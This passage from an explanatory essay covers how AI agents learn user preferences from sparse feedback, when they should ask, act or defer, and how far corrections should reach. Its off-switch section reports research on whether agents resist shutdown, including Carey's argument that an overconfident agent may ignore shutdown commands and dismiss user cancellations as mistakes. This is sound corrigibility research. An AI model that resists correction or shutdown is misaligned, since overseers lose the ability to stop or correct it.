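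Sadigh and colleagues learned the reward function from comparisons because people often find it hard to demonstrate what they want, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, or to rate it with a number. Their method reached the desired reward function faster than alternatives that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new ones, and they proved a bound on how many rounds it needs.

Christiano and colleagues introduced RLHF in 2017. RLHF reward models often need thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). A company can buy that many from a pool of raters, but no single user will supply them.

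Shenfeld and colleagues therefore choose the questions for each new user of a language model. After every answer, their system works out which reward functions are still plausible for that user. It then generates the pair of responses on which those reward functions disagree most with its current best estimate. With simulated raters, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

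Even with better questions, a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, called learning from comparisons very inefficient because it tries to recover a continuous, high-dimensional function from binary answers. Suppose the traveller's reward function has one weight for each of the eight choices in a booking, and the agent has to place each weight on a scale of 16 levels. That takes 4 bits per weight, or 32 answers in total if each gives a full bit, and each question takes some of her attention.

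### Learning from other users

The count so far assumes that every profile is equally likely, but in real populations some profiles are more common than others. Suppose ten of the 1,000 profiles evenly cover 90% of travellers, and the other 990 evenly cover the remaining 10%. The agent's average uncertainty about a new traveller is then about 4.5 bits instead of 9.97. Identifying a traveller with one of the ten common profiles takes about 3.5 bits.

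An agent can therefore use data from other users instead of asking its own user many questions, provided that it doesn't simply average that data. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that if two users have opposite tastes, a shared reward model satisfies neither.

Several methods from 2025 instead use other people's choices to find a few dimensions along which users differ, then estimate where a new user falls on each. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues, called PReF, writes the reward of user *i* as

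r_i(x, y) = λ_i¹ φ¹(x, y) + … + λ_i^J φ^J(x, y)

where *x* is the request and *y* the response. The base functions φ¹ to φ^J are the same for everyone, and the weights λ_i¹ to λ_i^J belong to the user. For flights, one base function might score cheapness and another might score comfort. The agent learns both kinds of quantity from its existing users. When a new user arrives, it keeps the base functions fixed and fits only her weights to her answers, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

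In September, the traveller paid €70 more for a direct flight. If other travellers who pay to avoid stops also pay to avoid early departures, one base function will combine the two preferences. The agent can then expect her to dislike early departures even if she has never mentioned them, so it needs fewer signals from her.

#### PReF

PReF needs 10 to 20 answers from a new user to learn their preferences. In one test, language models played 84 users, each with two traits, such as a preference for short responses. Another model then judged whether each user would prefer PReF's response to an unpersonalised one. PReF won 77% of comparisons after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20, where 50% would mean no improvement. This levelling off is roughly what the number of users predicts. Telling apart 84 equally likely users takes 6.4 bits of information, which 7 ideal answers could supply,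 or 12 if one in ten is wrong, so there should be little left to learn after that.

A second test used PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who had also described in writing how they wanted a model to behave. Responses based on those descriptions won 61.9% of the time, while PReF won 76.7% after only 5 answers. The test favoured PReF, though, so the gap may not mean that comparisons reveal more than users can put into words. PReF needs several people to judge the same pair of responses, which PRISM doesn't provide, so the researchers had language models supply the judgements. PReF therefore learned from simulated raters and was scored by a simulated judge, whereas real people had written the descriptions.

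The researchers also recruited 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons for PReF to learn from, then 15 more between a standard GPT-4o response and a personalised version. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This result with real people is encouraging because the base functions came entirely from the simulated users, who had only two traits each.

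#### LoRe

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same equation in *LoRe*. The main difference is that a user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so her reward function is always a weighted average of the base functions. They measured how often the method predicted which of two responses a new user would prefer, and compared its accuracy with that of a single reward model for everyone.

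| New users | Signals from each | Shared reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated users with very diverse preferences | 9 | 86% | 93% |
| 20 people who rated summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 60% | 66% |
| 643 PRISM participants | About 4 | 61% | 71% |

(The figures for the Reddit raters come from training on 100 examples from each existing user. With 150 examples each, LoRe's lead shrinks from 6 points to 2.)

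The PRISM result is the most relevant to sparse feedback, because the users are real people and each gave only about four signals. But learning from other users doesn't guarantee an improvement. Bose and colleagues tested two earlier personalisation methods on the same new participants, and both did slightly worse than the shared model.

#### FSPO

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, don't specify an equation for the user at all. FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimisation. The language model reads a few of the user's past choices as part of its prompt, and training teaches it to infer the rest. Each training step picks a user, shows the model N of her choices, and adjusts it to predict another choice that it hasn't seen:

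minimise over θ: E_user [ loss_θ(another choice | N known choices of the same user) ]

Here θ denotes the model's parameters and E_user the average over users. Each choice is between two options, so Singh and colleagues describe the N choices as an N-bit representation of the user, which can distinguish up to 2^N profiles.

FSPO was trained and tested on 1,500 simulated users. Its win rate against the unpersonalised model rose from 66% with one example to 69% with two, 72% with four and 83% with eight. In another version, the model first writes a description of the user based on the user's choices, then uses it to answer. This raised the win rate to 90%, almost the same as when the model was given the true description. In a test with 50 real people, FSPO without the description step won 68% of the time against the unpersonalised model.

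#### Simulated and real raters

PReF won 85% of comparisons with simulated users and 67% with volunteers, and FSPO won 83% and 68%. LoRe predicted 93% of simulated choices but only 66% to 71% of real ones. All three did worse with real people, but those tests differed in other ways too, so the gaps don't measure the effect of simulation exactly. A simulated user follows a short description consistently, while a real person may prefer long answers one day and short ones the next for reasons nobody recorded.

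Inconsistent answers sharply increase the number of signals needed. If people contradicted their own profile three times in ten, each answer would provide only 0.12 bits, and telling apart 1,000 profiles would take about 84 answers. LoRe's 71% accuracy on PRISM suggests that claims of success after 5 or 10 signals are optimistic when the raters are language models. It doesn't prove that people are this inconsistent, since some of the errors must be the model's.

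### Sharing one signal across decisions

An agent can also apply what it learns from one decision to others that share a feature with it. If each of the eight choices in a booking had three options, there would be 6,561 possible bookings. An agent that learned about each booking separately could use the correction "not this early" only if the same booking came up again. If it learned about the 24 individual options instead, the correction would affect every booking with an early departure.

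Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, apply this idea to how an agent works. Their system, FABLE, is a small statistical model that sits outside a language-model agent and sends it instructions, so it works even when nobody can retrain the agent. For each task it picks an action with three parts:

a = (m, τ, s)

where *m* is how the agent uses its memory, τ (tau) is how it gets missing information, for example by checking a source or asking the user, and *s* is the style of its response. After the task, FABLE receives one number between −1 and 1 for the whole action. It never learns which part the user liked, or how another action would have done.

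FABLE predicts that number as

E[y] = b(c, a) + φ(c, a)ᵀθ − λ × cost(c, a)

The default score *b* is a fixed estimate of how well action *a* suits an ordinary user in situation *c*. The middle term, the personal residual, is how far this user departs from that default, and the last term subtracts a penalty for carrying out the action. The vector φ lists the action's features, including its three parts, pairs of parts, and combinations of a part with the situation. FABLE learns only θ, the user's weight for each feature, so it doesn't use scarce feedback to learn what nearly everyone wants.

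A simplified case shows how FABLE spreads one reaction over several features. Suppose it uses only the three parts as features, starts each weight at zero, and assumes equal variance for the weights and the noise. The agent asks a question, and the user's reaction is 0.6 below the default prediction. The reaction doesn't show which part she disliked, so FABLE lowers all three weights by 0.15. In the next task the agent asks a question again, with a different memory setting and a different style, and the reaction is again 0.6 below the default prediction. Two reactions are enough to give asking questions the lowest weight, at −0.24, while the other four weights are at −0.12.

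FABLE chooses actions by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance taking the action that seems best against trying others that might be better. It draws one set of weights at random from the plausible ones, then picks the action that would be best if those weights were correct. When a weight is uncertain, the draws vary and FABLE tries different actions. As evidence accumulates, the draws become similar and its choices become more consistent. Before FABLE chooses, the surrounding software removes actions that the user or the rules forbid, so FABLE can't experiment with skipping a mandatory confirmation.

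#### What the guarantee covers

Jin and colleagues prove a bound on FABLE's regret, which is the total reward it loses over *n* tasks by not always choosing the best permitted action. With *d* features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, regret grows no faster than

d^(3/2) × √n

The average loss per task therefore shrinks towards zero as tasks accumulate. The proof assumes that the user's reaction is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, once the default score and cost are subtracted. Pairs of parts count as features, so the model can represent a user who dislikes questions only when the answer is also long, but not one who objects only to a particular combination of all three parts. The proof also assumes that the user's weights stay the same over time.

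For a user like the traveller, the bound guarantees very little. With 8 features and 40 tasks, the formula gives 143, but the worst possible regret is only 80 because reward runs from −1 to 1. Even if the hidden constants were as small as 1, the formula would exceed the worst possible regret until task 128. The analysis also assumes that the user reacts to every task, while the traveller reacts to one booking in twenty.

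#### Results on tau2-bench

The researchers tested FABLE on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent uses software tools to help simulated customers. Customers with one profile wanted short answers that started with the outcome, and those with the other wanted more explanation. FABLE learned from 20 tasks at a time and then attempted 20 new ones without further learning. The table shows how much better the full system did than four alternatives, with 95% confidence intervals. Reward combines task success (75%) with how well the answer's length suited the profile (25%), minus a small penalty.

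| Compared with | Reward | Fit to preferred length | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent without FABLE | +0.077 (0.027 to 0.127) | +0.281 (0.210 to 0.354) | +0.017 (−0.046 to 0.079) |
| FABLE without sharing between actions | +0.009 (−0.026 to 0.045) | +0.022 (0.004 to 0.038) | +0.004 (−0.046 to 0.054) |
| FABLE without learning from feedback | +0.005 (−0.041 to 0.051) | +0.024 (0.003 to 0.045) | 0.000 (−0.063 to 0.058) |
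| FABLE without the initial profile | +0.071 (0.026 to 0.116) | +0.163 (0.128 to 0.199) | +0.042 (−0.017 to 0.100) |

FABLE clearly made the answers fit the preferred length better. The researchers acknowledge that it didn't show any gain in task success, and they couldn't rule out a loss of more than two percentage points. Success on the airline tasks was 73% with FABLE and 85% without it, while on the telecom tasks it was 62% with FABLE and 48% without.

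In this test, giving FABLE the customer's profile at the start, a sentence or two of stated preferences, added 0.163 to the fit. Learning from 20 rounds of feedback added only 0.024, and sharing evidence between actions, the "factorized" part of FABLE's name, added 0.022.

But there were only 18 possible actions, so a system could try nearly all of them in 20 tasks. Sharing between actions should matter more when there are too many actions to try. In a simulated shopping task with 180 possible actions and 24 learning rounds per user, FABLE without an initial profile succeeded 8% of the time, and a version that learned about each user without sharing between actions succeeded 1%. These results are weaker evidence, because the researchers don't report how much the results vary between repeated runs.

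### Users unlike the others

Learning from other users helps most people at the expense of unusual ones. Imagine another traveller who pays extra for direct flights and likes to leave at 6 a.m., because he wants the whole day at his destination. If most people who pay for direct flights also hate early starts, the agent will infer from his first purchase that he does too, and will get worse at choosing his departure times. An agent with no knowledge of other travellers would not make this mistake.

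In the population with ten common profiles, a traveller with a common profile takes about 3.5 bits to identify, while a traveller with one of the 990 rare profiles takes 13.3 bits. That is more than the 9.97 bits the rare traveller would need if the agent treated all profiles as equally likely. At two ideal answers a year, the agent would identify the common traveller in under two years and the rare one in nearly seven.

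An average win rate can hide users for whom personalisation works badly. A rate of 67% could mean that four users in five prefer the personalised response 75% of the time and the fifth prefers it only 35% of the time. Simulated training data may also include too few unusual people. Singh and colleagues regenerated their data when the simulated users disagreed too much, because a model can transfer what it learns between users only if they have something in common. This is sensible for training, but it gives the model fewer examples of people who share little with anyone else.

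The usual reply is that the agent can treat what it learned from others as a starting point and revise it. FABLE does this with stated preferences by treating them as a limited number of past observations, which enough contrary feedback will outweigh. Allowing for such revision only slightly increases the information the agent needs from typical users. If the agent considered only the ten common profiles, it would need 3.3 bits to identify one of them, but it could never identify a rare one. Reserving 10% of its belief for the other 990 profiles adds just 0.15 bits for a typical user and makes the rare profiles identifiable.

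This is a good reason never to rule a preference out, but revision still depends on the user's signals, which are scarce. Revision also hasn't been tested much. The profiles that FABLE received on tau2-bench were correct, so those results don't show how quickly it would recover from a wrong one.

Revision also can't help when the agent can't represent what the user wants, as when the traveller changed flights to join a colleague. If nobody in the training data cared about a flight's emissions, PReF and LoRe would have no base function for emissions, so no choice of weights could express that concern. LoRe also can't represent a user whose taste isn't a weighted average of its base functions.

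Jin and colleagues prove that feedback can reveal only those preferences that distinguish between the actions the agent is permitted to take. In their example, a user has switched off the agent's memory. Her reactions can't show which kind of memory she would have liked, so the agent's belief about that stays the same however long she uses the agent. The same would happen if the traveller's employer banned an airline. The agent would learn nothing about her opinion of that airline while booking others, and if the employer lifted the ban, the agent's first guess would still come from other travellers.

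## When the agent should ask, act or wait to be corrected

An agent can ask the user a clarifying question before acting to find out what she wants. This can prevent a bad booking, but it also takes some of the attention she hoped to save by delegating. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz described how a program can weigh that benefit against the demand on the user's attention. His example was LookOut, which read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or enter an appointment.

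For each message, LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted this help. It could then do nothing, ask her, or go ahead. Each option has one value if she wants the help and another if she doesn't, so the expected value of going ahead is

*p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form, and the program picks the option with the highest expected value.

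Suppose the traveller receives an email inviting her to a meeting in Madrid, and her agent has to decide whether to book a flight. If she wants one and the agent does nothing, booking it herself takes $20 worth of her time. If the agent books a flight she doesn't want, cancelling it costs $60. Answering a question takes $5 worth of her attention, whether or not she wants the flight.

| Option | If she wants the flight | If she doesn't | Best when *p* is |
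|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −$20 | $0 | Below 25% |
| Ask | −$5 | −$5 | 25% to 92% |
| Book | $0 | −$60 | Above 92% |

The threshold between asking and booking gives a simple rule for an agent that has a booking in mind. It should ask when

chance of error × cost of error > cost of interrupting

If an error costs $60 and an interruption costs $5, the agent should ask when the chance of error is above 1 in 12. If it can't ask, it should book when the chance of error is below 1 in 4.

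The harm from a question or a mistake depends on the situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If the traveller is in a meeting and a question costs her $15, the agent should ask only if its chance of error is above 1 in 4. It could also wait until the meeting ends. Horvitz found that people spent more time on long messages before they wanted calendar help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when a message was long.

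LookOut also had a low-risk option for when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose. A booking agent could similarly hold a fare without paying for it.

The rule assumes that an answer always prevents the error. If answers prevent only half of the errors, a question is worth $5 only when the chance of error is above 1 in 6.

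### Thirty choices in a row

Suppose a trip involves thirty choices, and the agent has an independent 5% chance of getting each one wrong. Since 5% is less than 1 in 12, the agent never asks. The chance that all thirty choices are right is 0.95^30, or about 21%.

Whether the agent should have asked depends on how the costs of its errors add up. If each error adds a separate $60, the expected loss is 30 × 0.05 × $60 = $90. Asking thirty separate questions would cost $150, so the agent was right not to ask them.

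But one error may spoil the whole trip, as when a wrong date on the first flight makes the later bookings useless. Suppose a spoiled trip costs $300, however many errors it contains. Asking about one choice raises the chance of a faultless trip from 21.5% to 22.6%, which is worth $3.39, less than the $5 cost of asking. Asking about all thirty choices would cost $150 but save $236 on average. Each question becomes more valuable as the other choices become more certain, but an agent that evaluates its questions one at a time never asks the first.

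The agent can do better by asking about many choices together. Suppose the traveller reads a summary of the trip before the agent pays. Reading it takes attention worth $10 to her, and she catches half of the errors. She saves $45 if each error costs $60, and $76 if a single error is enough to spoil the trip.

An answer can also help with later trips if the agent stores it. If the same 5% doubt would otherwise affect ten bookings, settling it saves $3 on the first and up to $30 across all ten. An agent that considers only the current booking will ask too few questions.

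### The off-switch game

Horvitz's rule treats deferring to the user as a matter of costs and benefits. Researchers in AI safety have used similar reasoning to study whether a capable agent would let a person stop it at all. An agent with a fixed objective often has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the objective once someone has switched it off. A year before *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argued that uncertainty about the objective can remove this reason. Their basic argument has four premises:

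1. The agent's only aim is to do what is best for the user.
2. It doesn't know how good its planned action would be for her. Call this value U, and let doing nothing be worth 0.
3. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives her the chance to stop it.
4. She knows U and stops the action exactly when U is negative.

Given the agent's beliefs, acting at once is worth E[U] and switching itself off is worth 0. Proposing the action is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the user allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Proposing is therefore never worth less than acting or switching off, and it is worth more than both whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

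Suppose the agent believes that a flight has an 80% chance of being worth $40 to the traveller and a 20% chance of costing her $60. Booking it at once is worth $20 on average. Proposing it is worth $32, assuming she would decline a bad flight. The $12 difference is the chance of error times its cost, as in Horvitz's rule when interruptions are free. If the interruption costs $5, proposing is still $7 better.

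Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a user who sometimes chooses wrongly, following the exponential choice model described earlier. With β at 0.05 per dollar, proposing the flight is worth $27.60, still more than booking at once. With β at 0.01, she makes so many mistakes that proposing is worth only $14.90, and the agent should book without consulting her. They give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

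They also derived a formula for the advantage of waiting when the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the user allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is larger when the agent is less certain and when her decisions depend more closely on U. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

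Making an agent less certain would therefore make it more willing to defer, but also less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that agents created the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty reduced that value further when the agent had more actions to choose from, which suggests that deference sacrifices more value in complex tasks.

The off-switch game is an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In these games, the person and the agent both work towards the person's reward, but the agent can't observe that reward. The agent therefore has a reason to seek answers and corrections, which are evidence about what it should do.

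### Carey's objection from wrong priors

The agent's reason to defer depends on what it believes about the user. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the agent's initial belief explicit by having Nature draw the value of the action from a probability distribution. An agent that starts from the wrong distribution may see no reason to defer. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) presents scenarios in which errors in the agent's reward function remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command.

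Suppose the traveller's agent is wrongly certain that a 6 a.m. flight is worth $40 to her. With β at 0.05, it expects her to reject the flight by mistake 12% of the time. It therefore expects proposing the flight to be worth $4.77 less than booking it, even if asking is free. If she cancels the flight, the agent will treat the cancellation as a mistake, because it gives no probability to her disliking the flight.

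Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident agent would be hard to correct, and they left the effects of a wrong model to future work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate over whether CIRL's treatment of uncertainty is a strength or a flaw, citing Milli and colleagues for the first view and Carey for the second. The example of the toddler in the car supports the first view, because an agent that always obeys will also obey mistaken orders. But that argument holds only if the agent's model of the person is right, and Carey's objection is about agents whose model is wrong.

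*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent will shut down when it should. The agent must be certain of the hidden facts that affect the person's decision, know what the person has observed, and be able to carry out the shutdown. The person must also never request an unnecessary shutdown. These conditions are hard to meet even when booking flights. The agent may not know that the traveller's colleague is on a later flight, and the traveller sometimes taps the wrong button.

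Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. He acknowledges that simple ways of achieving this run into difficulties. In the traveller's case, the module might be ordinary software that the agent can't alter and that cancels any booking on her command. She could then always cancel the 6 a.m. flight, but the agent still wouldn't ask her before booking it.

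### PAHF's two kinds of feedback

An agent that is confidently wrong doesn't ask, so it has to learn of its error afterwards. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, combine questions before an action with corrections after it. Their system, PAHF, takes its name from the paper's title and repeats three steps:

1. **Before acting**, the agent searches its preference memory, a stored record of what this user likes. If the request is ambiguous and the memory doesn't help, it asks a question and stores the answer.
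2. **It acts** on the request, the situation, the stored preferences and any answer it has just received.
3. **After acting**, it receives a correction if it chose wrongly. A language model checks whether the correction contains personal information and, if so, updates the memory.

In one example, a household robot asks Kate which drink she prefers and learns that it is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and the robot brings Coke without asking because it thinks it already knows her preference. She tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day the robot again thinks it knows what she wants and brings tea, but she has since switched to coffee and has to correct it a second time.

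#### What Liang and colleagues prove

The proofs concern a series of T tasks in which the user's preferences change at most K times. Liang and colleagues call a task ambiguous if even the best guess from what the agent knows has at least a fixed chance of being wrong. The fraction of ambiguous tasks is γ (gamma).

Their first proposition is about preference drift, a change in what the user wants over time. If no task looks ambiguous but preferences can change, an agent that never uses corrections makes a number of errors proportional to T. An agent that updates after the first error following each change makes at most K errors.

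To prove the first half, they consider a user who wants one option until a randomly chosen task and another option from then on. Suppose the traveller wants the cheapest flight until some point in her forty bookings, and direct flights after that. Her requests look the same before and after the change, so an agent that ignores corrections can't tell when she changed her mind. Its best strategy is to switch halfway through the bookings, and it will still make ten errors on average, while an agent that learns from one correction makes only one.

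This proof assumes that the agent sees no ambiguity and so asks nothing. The proposition doesn't cover an agent that expects preferences to change, which would become less sure of an old preference and could ask whether it still held.

The second proposition covers ambiguous tasks when preferences stay the same. An agent that never asks makes a number of errors proportional to γT. Suppose instead that it asks *k* questions on each ambiguous task, each with *m* possible answers, and that every answer cuts the probability of a wrong choice to at most 1/*m* of its previous value. The expected number of errors on those tasks is then at most γT × m^−k.

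Together, the propositions show that the expected number of errors for an agent that asks and also learns from corrections is

O(K + γT × m^−k)

where O means "at most, up to a constant factor". In the proof the factor is 1, so the bound is easy to calculate. Suppose the traveller's preferences change twice in forty bookings, 30% of the bookings are ambiguous, and each question has three possible answers, such as morning, afternoon or evening. With a $60 error and a $5 question, the bound gives:

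| Questions per ambiguous booking | Expected errors, at most | Cost of errors | Cost of questions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 12 = 14 | $840 | $0 | $840 |
| 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 | $360 | $60 | $420 |
| 2 | 2 + 1.3 = 3.3 | $200 | $120 | $320 |
| 3 | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 | $147 | $180 | $327 |

On these figures, the agent should ask two questions per ambiguous booking. After two, the chance of error is still 1 in 9, above the 1-in-12 threshold, but a third question would remove only two thirds of that risk. This would save $4.44 on average, less than the question costs. Asking more questions about ambiguous bookings would not prevent the two errors that follow the changes in preference.

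#### The four-phase test

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF with simulated users. In the household domain, a robot fetched or put away objects for 40 users. In the shopping domain, an agent served 20 users, choosing one of three products or none. The wrong products often differed from an acceptable one in a single feature.

The test had four phases. In the first, the agent started with an empty memory and learned each user's preferences from feedback. In the second, it faced new tasks without feedback. In the third, the researchers changed the users' preferences and repeated the original tasks with feedback. In the fourth, the agent faced new tasks under the changed preferences, again without feedback. The table gives the percentage of tasks that a GPT-4o agent completed correctly in the second and fourth phases.

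| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

The household results fit the first proposition. After the change, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than an agent with no memory, because it relied on what it had stored and rarely asked again. In shopping, however, the same agent improved from 34.4% to 56.0%, which the proposition doesn't predict.

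Liang and colleagues conclude that agents need both kinds of feedback, but the table gives stronger support for corrections. After the change, PAHF beat the corrections-only agent by 0.5 points in the household domain, well within the margin of error, and by 3.4 points in shopping. Questions helped more during the learning phases, where they prevented many of the agent's early errors. An agent limited to corrections can learn only after making a mistake that someone has to deal with.

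GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-4.1, a better model, did better in one of the two domains. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, PAHF reached 78.8% on household tasks after the change and 67.4% in shopping. Both agents could ask at most one question per task, which made shopping particularly hard because a suitable product had to satisfy several preferences.

### If the user lets errors pass

The bound assumes that users answer truthfully and correct every error. The simulated users did correct the agent's errors, but the traveller might take a slightly inconvenient flight without comment, and the agent would then keep its outdated record of her preference.

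Suppose she corrects each error with probability *r*, independently of the others. After a change in her preferences, the chance that she first corrects the agent on its *n*th error is r × (1 − r)^(n−1). The agent therefore makes 1/*r* errors per change on average, and the first term of the bound grows from K to about K/*r*. If she corrects one error in four, each change leads to about four errors instead of one. In the example with two questions per ambiguous booking, the expected total rises from 3.3 errors to 9.3.

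If she corrects one error in ten, the agent will make an average of ten errors each time her preferences change, provided she makes enough bookings. If she makes only twenty before her preferences change again, the expected number of errors is 8.8. These calculations probably overstate the harm, because people are more likely to complain about expensive errors than cheap ones, so the errors she lets pass may cost less than $60 each.

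Sparse correction also makes checking old preferences more useful. If the traveller corrects every error, an outdated preference costs her $60. If she corrects one in ten, it could cost her around $500 over twenty bookings, so a $5 question about it is much easier to justify.

But the agent doesn't know which preference has changed. Suppose each one changes about once in forty bookings. After four bookings, the chance that a given preference is out of date is above 1 in 12, so Horvitz's rule would have the agent check it about ten times a year. With a dozen stored preferences, that could mean 120 questions a year. The agent would do better to show her several preferences at once, or to check only those that matter for an expensive booking.

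### When questions make the answer worse

All of this assumes that the agent makes good use of what users tell it. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 language models on ten sets of problems in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. Each simulated user had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as how much jargon or empathy it should contain. Users answered the model's questions but volunteered nothing else.

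Each model worked under three conditions. It answered without knowing anything about the user, answered after asking questions over up to five turns, or received the full list of preferences at the start. Li and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a model achieved by asking:

100 × (fit after asking − fit without asking) / (fit with full list − fit without asking)

A score of 100 means asking worked as well as having the full list. A negative score means the answer suited the user worse than a generic one. Of the 210 combinations of model and problem set, 61 (29%) had negative scores, and the highest score was 40.3. OpenAI's o3 scored −50.4 on logic problems, but its o4-mini scored above zero on all ten sets, so asking doesn't always do harm.

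The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average. Li and colleagues suggest that the models overcorrected, changing parts of the answer that had been acceptable. Asking more questions was associated with a better fit overall, but when the researchers forced models to ask a fixed number, additional questions improved the fit on social reasoning and worsened it on mathematics and science.

Accuracy also fell, from 65.2% without personalisation to 61.8% when the models had the full list of preferences and 60.1% after asking. About two thirds of the loss therefore occurred even when the models didn't have to ask. Trying to suit the user seems to have interfered with solving the problems, especially in mathematics.

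These results come from 2024 and 2025 models, and language models wrote the preferences and judged the answers. They still show that the ask-or-act rule must include an estimate of how the agent will use the reply. If the reply makes the outcome worse, asking is a mistake even when the interruption is no burden to the user.

### Training agents to ask better questions

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, tried to improve agents' questions through reinforcement learning. They took precise coding and research tasks, rewrote the instructions to be vague, and gave the precise version to a simulated user, whom the agent could ask for the missing details. Each simulated user also had one of 20 preferences about the interaction, such as getting no questions or getting them only at the beginning.

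Their method, PPP, adds up three rewards, for productivity, proactivity and personalisation. The first depends on completing the task, and the third on respecting the user's preference about the interaction. The second depends on how hard the questions are to answer:

| Question | Example | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | The user already knows the answer from the precise instructions | +0.05 if all questions are of this kind |
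| Medium effort | The user thinks about it and has to reply "I don't know" | −0.1 for each question |
| High effort | The user would have to inspect code or consult documents | −0.5 for each question |

Training caps the total reward at 1, so the penalty for a high-effort question is half the most an agent can receive. This is a version of Horvitz's trade-off, except that easy questions carry no penalty, whereas Horvitz penalizes every interruption.

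After Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, its score on vague coding tasks, in which it had to find the functions that needed changing, rose from 38.6 to 56.3. The share of sessions in which it asked only questions that took little effort to answer and didn't leave the user with avoidable work rose from 43.7% to 75.6%. Its score for following users' preferences about the interaction rose from 69.1% to 89.3%. Its overall score, averaged over coding and research, rose by 16.7 points to 62.0, compared with 40.4 for GPT-5.

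The agent also learned when to ask. After training, it asked at least one question in every vague coding task, up from half before, but it still seldom asked when the instructions were precise. Training for task success alone raised the coding score slightly more, to 56.8, but respect for users' preferences fell from 69.1% to 57.4%.

The researchers then recruited 33 people with programming experience, who completed 300 sessions with three agents. The participants gave the PPP agent an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The PPP agent scored almost as high as GPT-5 even though it resolved fewer of the problems (71% against 85%), so its questions probably made up for some of its weaker coding.

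The PPP agent asked questions in 98% of these sessions, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. Some still complained that it asked excessive or generic questions, or that it repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail. It also asked more high-effort questions than the other two agents, even though training penalized them heavily. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the same question taking simulated and real users different amounts of effort. A simulated user that has the precise instructions can answer many questions that a real person would have to look up.

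## How far a correction should reach and how long it should last

A correction helps with later tasks only if the agent knows the correction's scope, meaning the range of later situations it applies to. If a traveller says "not the 6 a.m. flight" about a trip to a client, she may mean this trip, all work trips or every trip. All three readings rule out the same flight today, so the agent can't tell from today's booking which one she meant.

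If an agent reads the user's correction too narrowly, it will book another 6 a.m. flight and she will have to correct it again. Reading it too broadly would rule out early flights for her holidays, when she would happily get up at four to save €100. *RLVF* (2024) calls this second mistake overgeneralisation, which means applying feedback to prompts where it isn't relevant. In its experiments on language models, which used prompts inside and outside the scope of the feedback, a training method called C3PO substantially reduced overgeneralisation, and the models followed the feedback only slightly less often where it did apply.

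The traveller will notice if the agent applies her correction too narrowly, because an early flight will appear in her calendar. She probably won't notice if it applies the correction too broadly, because it shows her only the flight it booked and not the cheaper one it left out.

### When to generalise without asking

Suppose that wrongly applying the correction costs the traveller $40 in a higher fare she doesn't notice, while correcting the agent again costs her $10 in time and annoyance. Let *p* be the probability that the correction applies to the next booking. The agent should generalise silently only if the expected cost of wrong use is below the expected cost of another correction:

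(1 − *p*) × $40 < *p* × $10

This holds when *p* is above 80%. The threshold is E / (E + C), where E is the loss from an unnoticed error and C is the loss from a correction.

The agent doesn't have to settle on one reading of her words. It can add up the probabilities of all the readings that cover the booking in front of it:

| What she meant | Probability | Covers the next work trip? | Covers the next holiday? |
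|---|---|---|---|
| This trip only | 30% | No | No |
| All work trips | 50% | Yes | No |
| Every trip | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| **Chance that the correction applies** | | **70%** | **20%** |

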